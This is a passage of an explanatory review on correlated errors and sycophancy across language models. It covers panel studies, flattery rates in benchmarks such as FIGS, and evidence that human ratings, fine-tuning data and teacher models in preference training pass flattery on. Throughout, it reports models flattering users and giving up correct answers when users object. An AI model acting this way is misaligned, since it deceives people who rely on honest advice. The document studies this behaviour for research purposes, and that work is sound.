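More recent studies have looked at whole panels of models. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and estimated that they were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Each model was given pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

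The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The majority answer of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent models would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

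Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the overlap in their mistakes. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Human annotators' mistakes overlapped much less. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels for each item from the hundred available, and estimated that these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, depending on the set of questions. The nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same sets. But drawing labels at random from a pool hides any bias that one person shows across items. The comparison also favors people because the correct answer is whatever most of them chose. If the models share a different idea of what counts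 as a contradiction, they will all seem wrong together. This may have happened, since about half of the mistakes on the 51 items that all nine models got wrong were incorrect answers of "contradiction".

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a larger panel at Amazon to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the color is silver". They gave seven models three differently worded prompts each, which made 21 judges. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges using the same model and 0.34 between judges using different models. By the formula for the effective number of advisers, seven models with one prompt each would be worth about 2.3 independent judges, so the other 14 judges added only about 0.3.

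Scarinci and colleagues' panel scored about 95%, compared with 92% for its best member. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one set of questions and failed to do so on the others. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three-judge panels of different models averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. An expert checked 100 answers on which all 21 judges agreed and found nothing to correct. These figures somewhat overstate the panel's accuracy, because experts reviewed a label only when the panel disputed it, but the expert also overturned only 12 of 400 undisputed labels. A panel can still be useful when it is equivalent to only two or three independent judges, especially if a text settles the question.

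### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Forecasts seem at first to show even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three work like "a single oracle with noise".

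That conclusion is too strong, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and write down random probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts will usually be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

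Spiro also looked for signs that this bias had reached human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the combined forecast of Metaculus users tended to move towards the models' answers. It also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no significant influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so a modest influence remains possible. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

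The models may instead have learned the bias from human writing. Before ChatGPT launched, Metaculus users overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance disappeared after the launch. But Spiro compared only five topics, so either result could be due to chance.

Researchers can measure how similar models' responses are even when a question has no correct answer. Kohli cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues found strikingly similar responses to open-ended tasks from models in the same family and from models in different families. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's responses did. Similar responses are not necessarily mistaken, but someone who asks three chatbots how to make peace with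 a sister may get the same idea from all three.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone can make models' errors correlate, even if the models have nothing in common except the test. Suppose that half of a test is so easy that no model gets it wrong, and that each model independently gets 60% of the other half wrong. Out of 100 questions, each model then gets 30 wrong and any two models get the same 18 wrong. The resulting error correlation is 0.43, which is higher than the average in Kohli's panel.

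Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against several earlier studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote. They reanalyzed the same two sets of exam questions with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the right and wrong answers. They also allowed for wrong options that nearly every model tends to choose, whereas the 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. The excess agreement on Helm shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

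However, this method can hide similarity between models because it infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will seem hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

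Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the Helm models are truly alike or whether the same questions are just hard for all of them. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who developed the models more than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

Kohli's result partly withstands the objection. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with finer groups of items. But some items may be hard for models and easy for people, so the method used by Jo and colleagues might explain more of the gap. In the Amazon panel, difficulty could account for much of the 0.34 correlation between different models, but it can't explain why the correlation is higher when two judges use the same model, because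 all the judges saw the same products.

Two chatbots may both answer a question wrongly because it is hard or because the models are alike. If everyone finds the question hard, a human adviser will probably get it wrong too, but if only the models do, a person might catch the mistake. To decide between asking a second chatbot and asking a friend, we need to know how people do on the same questions. Kohli's simulated panels of annotators suggest that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do, but for the reasons already given, the panels are weak evidence.

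### How often current models flatter

Models that flatter can usually give the right answer, so we can't assume that their flattery overlaps as much as their factual mistakes do. The newest comparisons show large differences in how often models flatter. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user presses for agreement over five messages. In one example, a team lead wants the assistant to accept, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An AI judge decided whether the assistant had been sycophantic at any point.

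Five of the eight models failed in about half or more of the conversations. The most common failure was giving up a sound position because the user insisted. The table gives results for five models, including the highest and lowest rates. For four of them, Pulipaka and colleagues also tried adding instructions to be accurate and warm.

| Model | Sycophantic by default | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|
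| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | – |

A company can therefore change how much its assistant flatters without retraining it. Instructions that stressed accuracy alone reduced Gemini's rate further, to 7.4%, but made its replies cold. In a separate set of 110 conversations, it ignored, misrepresented or otherwise mishandled what users said about their feelings 42% of the time, up from 5.5%.

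Ordinary users probably encounter less flattery than these rates suggest, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the conversations to provoke it. They also wrote two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek's model failed on only one, they kept that one. This probably made the test harder for DeepSeek's model in particular.

When two models flatter at very different rates, a second opinion from the less flattering one must sometimes help. Gemini flattered in 64.4% of the conversations and Grok in 26.2%, so in at least 38% Gemini flattered and Grok did not. A Gemini user who then asked Grok would get an answer without flattery in at least 59% of the cases where Gemini had flattered. Asking Gemini after Grok might not help at all, because Gemini could have flattered in every conversation where Grok did.

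A second opinion is almost useless if both models flatter nearly all the time, even if their errors are unrelated. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with access to stored notes about the user's beliefs. Average failure rates ranged from 89% on health prompts to 99% on financial ones. If two models each fail on 99% of prompts, they must both fail on at least 98% of them.

More accurate models seem to flatter less. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.73 between a model's accuracy and its sycophancy rate. If flattery follows the pattern that Kim and colleagues found on exam questions, the most accurate models will flatter less often, but a larger share of their remaining flattery will occur in the same cases across models.

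### Whether they flatter in the same situations

Small changes in wording can make nearly all models more agreeable. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. Each model had to answer yes or no to versions of a question such as "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Luna is the better choice, right?" A third version ended in "maybe?" Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model that consistently preferred one would say yes half the time.

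| Model | Says yes to a neutral question | Says yes to "right?" | Says yes to "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25% | 4% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 27% | 63% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 27% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 50% | 79% |
| Average of all 106 models | 48% | 41% | 68% |

Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more with users who asked "maybe?" than with users who asked "right?". When the user said they had already settled on an option, agreement rose in 105 models, by 24 points on average. Some of the extra agreement with "maybe?" is legitimate, because a model can reasonably accept that either option might be better.

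Models that respond to wording in the same way tend to agree with the same users. Suppose that half of all users write "maybe?", half write "right?", and two models' answers are otherwise unrelated. Based on the figures in the table, the correlation would be about 0.1 between the answers of GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about 0.2 between those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. These correlations come from varying a single word, whereas a user who gives two chatbots the same account of a quarrel gives both the same wording throughout.

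Models differ more in how they respond to "right?", which significantly reduced agreement in 35 models and increased it in eight, compared with the neutral question. Most of the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google resisted this pressure to agree, while DeepSeek's did not. A user who seeks approval this way might therefore get different answers from different companies' models.

Several other studies have found situations in which models tend to flatter more:

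- **Subject:** Pulipaka and colleagues found the most failures in conversations about family and friends, and the fewest in science and technology. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), sycophancy rose markedly in every model on subjective questions.
- **Language:** Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, compared six small, openly available models in 38 languages. In languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, all six favored flattering replies more often than in widely used languages, by 11 to 36 percentage points.
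- **Argument:** *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes adding a wrong answer to each problem as the user's opinion. No model was immune. Performance fell by 34% on average when the wrong answer came with a plausible justification that another model had written.

Every model is more likely to flatter users in certain cases, so a second chatbot may be least likely to object when someone asks about a family quarrel, sounds unsure and writes in a language that makes up little of the models' training text.

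However, the patterns don't show how often two particular models flatter the same person about the same thing. Researchers normally publish a rate for each model, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how strongly flattery errors correlate between models. Pulipaka and colleagues gave all eight models the same scenarios and released them, so other researchers could calculate that correlation.

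That number would make a large difference for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, which each flattered in about 27% of the conversations. If their lapses are unrelated, both flattered in about 7% of the conversations. If the correlation is 0.39, as on Kohli's sentence pairs, both did in about 15%, and if their lapses overlap as much as possible, both did in about 26%. When Grok flatters a user, GPT-6 Astra would also flatter them about a quarter of the time in the first case, a little over half of the time in the second, and every time in the third.

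## Shared training text and human ratings as sources of flattery

If rival companies' models flatter in the same cases, the most likely common sources are the people who rate answers and the text that models learn to imitate. Newer evidence suggests that much of the flattery is present before training uses any ratings, although researchers long blamed mainly the raters.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

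Suppose the teenager's complaint about dinner comes up in a rating task. The rater sees two answers, one saying that the anger is justified and one asking about the mother's week, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

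probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, raters choose A 50% of the time. If A leads by one point, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. The gap between the scores is the log-odds of the choice, or the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

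The reward model learns from the requests, the answers and the raters' choices, but not from their reasons for them, so a slight preference for agreeable answers carries over to requests that no rater has seen.

When developers then use these scores to train the assistant, they limit how far it drifts from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes an idealized version of this step, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β is how strongly training favors high scores.

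### Ratings that several developers have used

Anthropic published one of the best-known collections of ratings, HH-RLHF, in which paid crowdworkers chose between pairs of answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic used some of this data to train the reward model for Claude 2. The *Llama 2* report (2023) lists about 166,000 of Anthropic's comparisons among the training data for Meta's reward models. They were a small part of the total, which *Skywork-Reward* (2024) puts at about 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million that Meta produced itself.

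Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has probably had a wider influence. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's leaderboard ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses Arena and that people have submitted more than ten million comparisons.

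Developers can learn from these visitors. When a company tests an unreleased model on the site, Arena shares the conversations with the company to help it improve the model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's test prompts and OpenAI 20.4%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles the site's conversations. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

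A company can also adapt to the voters' taste without training on their votes, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the most popular one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site before Llama 4's release. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, then called LMArena, as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also told visitors that developers learn from their feedback which phrasing sounds more helpful.

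Google and OpenAI receive largely different votes from the same crowd of visitors. If those visitors like to hear that they are right, each company can learn this from the votes it receives.

We don't know how much this matters for current assistants. The leading companies don't publish full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much weight they give Arena votes, whether any of them still use HH-RLHF, or how far their privately hired raters share the same tastes. AI judges, rather than people, also make some of the choices.

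### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic argued early on that human ratings cause sycophancy. They showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all flattered users in several ways, such as praising an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. Because the developers had trained all five with human feedback, the team then looked for the cause in the ratings.

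"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested which features of an answer predicted human raters' choices, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

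The team also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

In a later, broader study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters in five countries. They kept the conversations in which the user made a claim, and had an AI judge rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then checked whether the answer people preferred was more or less agreeable than the one they rejected.

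| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both are equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer is less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims (points) | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral claims (points) | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

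Much of this preference is reasonable, because raters should favor agreement when the user is right. The study also compared how often inappropriate agreement appeared only in the preferred answer with how often it appeared only in the rejected one. It was more common in preferred answers by just 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But if most users in the data are right, a reward model may still learn to give agreement a high score without checking whether the user is right.

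Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer at almost the same rate, 58.8% in one dataset and 58.9% in the other, excluding ties. But on invalid moral claims, the margin in favor of the agreeable answer was about seven times as large in Chatbot Arena as in HH-RLHF. Two assistants trained on one dataset each might therefore flatter about equally often but in different cases. If both were trained on Arena votes, they would be more likely to fail together on moral questions.

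Arena visitors vote on answers to their own messages, which may explain their preference for moral approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that ratings produce more flattery when people judge answers to their own requests, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will favor an answer that repeats it. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were told to choose as if they had written the requests, which probably gave them less of a stake in being right than Arena visitors have.

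The figures for narrow categories such as invalid moral claims are less certain than the overall ones, because they may rest on only slightly more than 100 comparisons, the cutoff Bhattacharjee and colleagues used for reporting a category. Their results also depend on an AI judge, which decided whether one answer in each pair was more agreeable or the two were tied. When they repeated the analysis with two other judges, all three rated preferred answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset. But any two judges gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs.

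Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, drawn from three other datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. Those raters seem to have rewarded a gentle tone more than agreement with the user's story.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

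A modest preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. In HH-RLHF, 58.8% of choices without ties favored the more agreeable answer, which is a log-odds of about 0.35. In Community Alignment the figure is 52.5%, or about 0.10. Suppose these are the reward gaps between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and that the assistant initially gives each answer half of the time. Under the idealized formula, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.35β) or e^(0.10β):

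| Optimization strength (β) | Agrees after training, gap of 0.35 | Agrees after training, gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 52% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 97% | 73% |

At a strength of 1, the assistant agrees about as often as raters prefer agreement, and at higher strengths it agrees more often than that. The result also depends on how often the assistant agrees at the start. An assistant that initially agrees only 1% of the time, because it reliably gives the right answer, would agree less than 6% of the time at a strength of 5, even with the larger gap.

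This example leaves out ties, which make up 40% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and 70% of those in Community Alignment. It also attributes raters' entire preference for the more agreeable answer to agreeableness, although they may have chosen that answer because it was clearer or more accurate. Finally, it treats all requests alike, although raters' preferences vary with the topic and with whether the user is right.

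Another problem is that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that the average of the log-odds matters, and this can differ from the log-odds of the average win rate. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons, but is so bad in the tenth that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then favor agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative, so training would at first push the assistant away from agreement.

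The paper therefore also measured reward gaps directly, using questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

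Researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made flattery more common on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and rarer on the others. Training on ratings can therefore change which questions a model flatters on without much changing how often it flatters overall. If two companies' reward models favor agreement on the same questions, training would push both assistants towards flattery on those questions.

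The same analysis helps explain how an assistant can side with both parties to a quarrel. Raters may favour neither mothers nor teenagers but still like answers that support whoever is asking. A dataset with equal numbers of complaints from each side would not correct this, because raters would prefer the supportive answer in both cases.

### Flattery before preference training

Sharma and colleagues had already found reasons to doubt that human ratings explain all flattery. When they selected answers with Claude 2's reward model, two kinds of flattery became less common. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's final training stage, but the model was already flattering users before then, so they concluded that earlier stages probably contribute.

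Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up this suspicion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. They gave each version three tests. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. The third was the ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy. Higher scores mean more flattery.

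| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Objections | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Objections | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
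| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

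The 92% figure understates how important preference training sometimes was. A model that agreed with users' opinions at random would score 50%, and Tülu 3 already scored 72.1% after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning added 12.7 points and preference training added 7.2, so preference training accounted for more than a third of the increase after pretraining.

Some of the jump on ELEPHANT may also reflect ordinary politeness. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that ELEPHANT counts warmth towards sycophancy when it scores single replies. In all three models, supervised fine-tuning sharply raised emotional validation and indirect language, which any model might pick up as it learns to write like an assistant. Accepting the user's framing is harder to explain as politeness, and it was already common after pretraining.

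When faced with objections, all three models tested by Yang and colleagues gave up their answers less often after supervised fine-tuning than after pretraining alone. Yao and colleagues instead found that every version with later training gave up its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. The two teams used different questions and kinds of objections. Pretrained models also often write garbled replies in open conversation, which makes their scores less reliable.

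Yang and colleagues also recorded how a model's internal activity differed between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. They confirmed that adding this difference to the model's activity could make its replies more flattering, then measured how strongly each training dataset produced the same pattern. On average, examples for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training scored about equally in SmolLM3, while fine-tuning examples scored higher in Tülu 3 and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

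This suggests that fine-tuning is the larger source, but doesn't prove it. A model may learn more from one comparison than from one example answer, so counting examples can't show how much each stage contributed. In all three models, the preferred answers scored higher on this measure than the rejected ones, so the ratings did lean towards flattery, though they seem to have had a limited effect.

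These findings are compatible with the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If reward models favor agreement on some questions and correction on others, the effects can partly cancel out in an average score. Yang and colleagues measured how much each model flattered at each stage, so their results don't show whether preference training moved the flattery to different cases.

### If the common source is text

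If models learn much of their flattery from ordinary text, a company can't remove it by hiring different raters. After pretraining alone, the three models sided with users' opinions at almost the same rate, between 71.4% and 72.1%, although different developers had trained them. One possible reason is that people often write for readers who share their views, so a model that predicts text learns to follow an opinion with text that agrees with it. Rival companies that train on similar web text would then start with models that flatter about equally often, but similar rates don't show that the models agree with the same users.

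This would make some fixes less useful than they seem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty would be just large enough to keep flattery from rising during preference training. Even if that worked perfectly, the assistant would keep whatever flattery it had learned before that training. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should instead select and edit their data from pretraining onwards.

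A company can change its example answers more easily than the text of the web. A developer could include more examples in which the assistant politely disagrees. Two developers who chose their examples separately might end up with assistants that flatter in different cases. Yang and colleagues therefore place more responsibility on developers' choices of data than on the public's taste.

However, their three models are small, with between three and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger commercial models may behave differently. AI models from leading companies also wrote a sizable part of the example answers. Those models had already gone through preference training, so human ratings may have indirectly influenced the supervised fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the companies don't publish how they train their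 models.

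## AI judges and distillation as sources of shared flattery

Companies that hire different raters and write their own example answers can still end up with similar assistants if the same AI model helps train them. That model can act as a teacher, writing answers for another model (the student) to learn from, which is called distillation. It can also act as a judge, choosing the best of several answers.

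### Why developers use models as raters and writers

Models can produce or grade answers much more cheaply than people and in far larger numbers, which *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives as the main reasons for using them. The paper also notes that researchers commonly rely on the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, for both writing and judging. If many developers want the best available model, many will choose the same one.

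Models from two companies, Alibaba and OpenAI, influenced nearly all of the preference data used to train OLMo 3, one of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested. The data consist of 260,000 pairs of answers. In 125,000 of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 openly available models.

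Different human raters' quirks partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a single AI judge applies the same quirks to every pair of responses. Two developers who train hard on the same judge's scores will therefore tend to produce assistants that flatter users in the same quarrels. Two unrelated judges would favor flattery in the same quarrels only by chance.

### How a student learns a difference that no example shows

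A teacher model can pass on flattery even if its answers contain none. Blank, Ying and colleagues demonstrated this with the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, they objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook gave a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

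OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Blank and colleagues then repeated the preference training with each half of the data separately. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the increase, while the pairs from the two Qwen models made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than the full dataset did.

The developers used the two Qwen models because a student model can learn from the difference in quality between a strong model's answers and a weak model's. But the two models also differ in other ways. For example, under the same objections, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

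OLMo 3's preference training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the student so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. The choices still imply a score for each answer. If one teacher wrote every preferred answer and another wrote every rejected answer, the score that best explains the choices is:

implied score = ln(p_C / p_R)

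Here p_C is the probability that the teacher of the preferred answers would write a given answer, and p_R is the probability that the other teacher would. An answer that both are equally likely to write scores zero. Training therefore rewards whatever the first teacher does more often than the second, including habits the developer never meant to pass on. Qwen3-32B is about 22 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to abandon a correct answer, so the implied score for doing so is about 3.1, the natural logarithm of 22.

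The training data contain almost no conversations in which a user objects, so this is a prediction about situations the student was hardly trained on. To test it, Blank and colleagues trained 15 new students with different pairs of teachers. They compared each student's rate of giving up correct answers with ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two teachers' rates. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). The table gives some of the results, with each teacher's rate in brackets.

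| Teacher of the preferred answers | Teacher of the rejected answers | Student gives up correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | None | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
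| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

Swapping the labels on the original Qwen pair gives the clearest result. The student's rate fell from 35% (38% in the paper's appendix) to 0.6%, with the same prompts and teachers. Swapping labels would be a poor remedy in practice, because it also trains the student to prefer the weaker model's answers. The student's accuracy on the full exam was 39%, compared with 58% under the original labels, partly because it often ran out of space before naming an option.

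A difference in sycophancy may not be the whole explanation. In most of the pairs, the larger model was also more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect of size from that of sycophancy. In the OLMo-2 pair, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its answers did produce the more sycophantic student. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and preferring its answers still doubled the student's sycophancy rate. Perhaps students also become more compliant when they learn from two models with a wide gap in ability.

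The training method also affects how sycophantic the student becomes. Six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. When the student only imitated the preferred answers, its sycophancy rate rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as under DPO. Imitation is the simpler form of distillation, so a company that only trains its model to copy a rival's answers may pass on less sycophancy than one that contrasts those answers with a weaker model's.

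### Why filtering the data did not remove it

A developer who read OLMo 3's preference data would find little to object to. Only 4% of the examples have more than one exchange. A user makes a factual correction in 11 of those, and the assistant never wrongly gives in.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes a different route to sycophancy, in which raters reward agreement and the reward model learns to do the same. Blank and colleagues checked for this by having an AI judge score how far each answer endorsed the user's position. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with users about equally. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. The visible content of the data should therefore have taught the student model to correct people.

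Blank and colleagues next tried to use the model's internal activity to find the harmful examples. They recorded how preference training had changed that activity, and removed the training pairs that pushed it most strongly in the same direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples this way had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behavior, but here removing as many as 60,000 had little effect.

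They also searched for the pairs that should teach the most compliance. Under OLMo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. Sycophancy did rise with the number of pairs. The student gave up 14% of its correct answers after training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models, 27% after 50,000, and 33% after 100,000. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a developer can't remove it without discarding most of the data.

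Flattery can therefore be harder to detect when it comes from a shared teacher model than when it comes from shared human ratings. A company can inspect its ratings and find that people prefer answers that approve of the user, for example on moral questions. It could inspect a teacher's answers just as carefully and still miss the flattery that a model would learn from them. Two companies that buy or copy answers from the same teacher might each conclude that their data are free of flattery.

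### One sycophantic teacher or many teachers

Training on answers from many teacher models produced less sycophancy than training on answers from a single sycophantic one. OLMo 3 gave up 21% of its correct answers when it was trained only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, which contained answers from 23 models.

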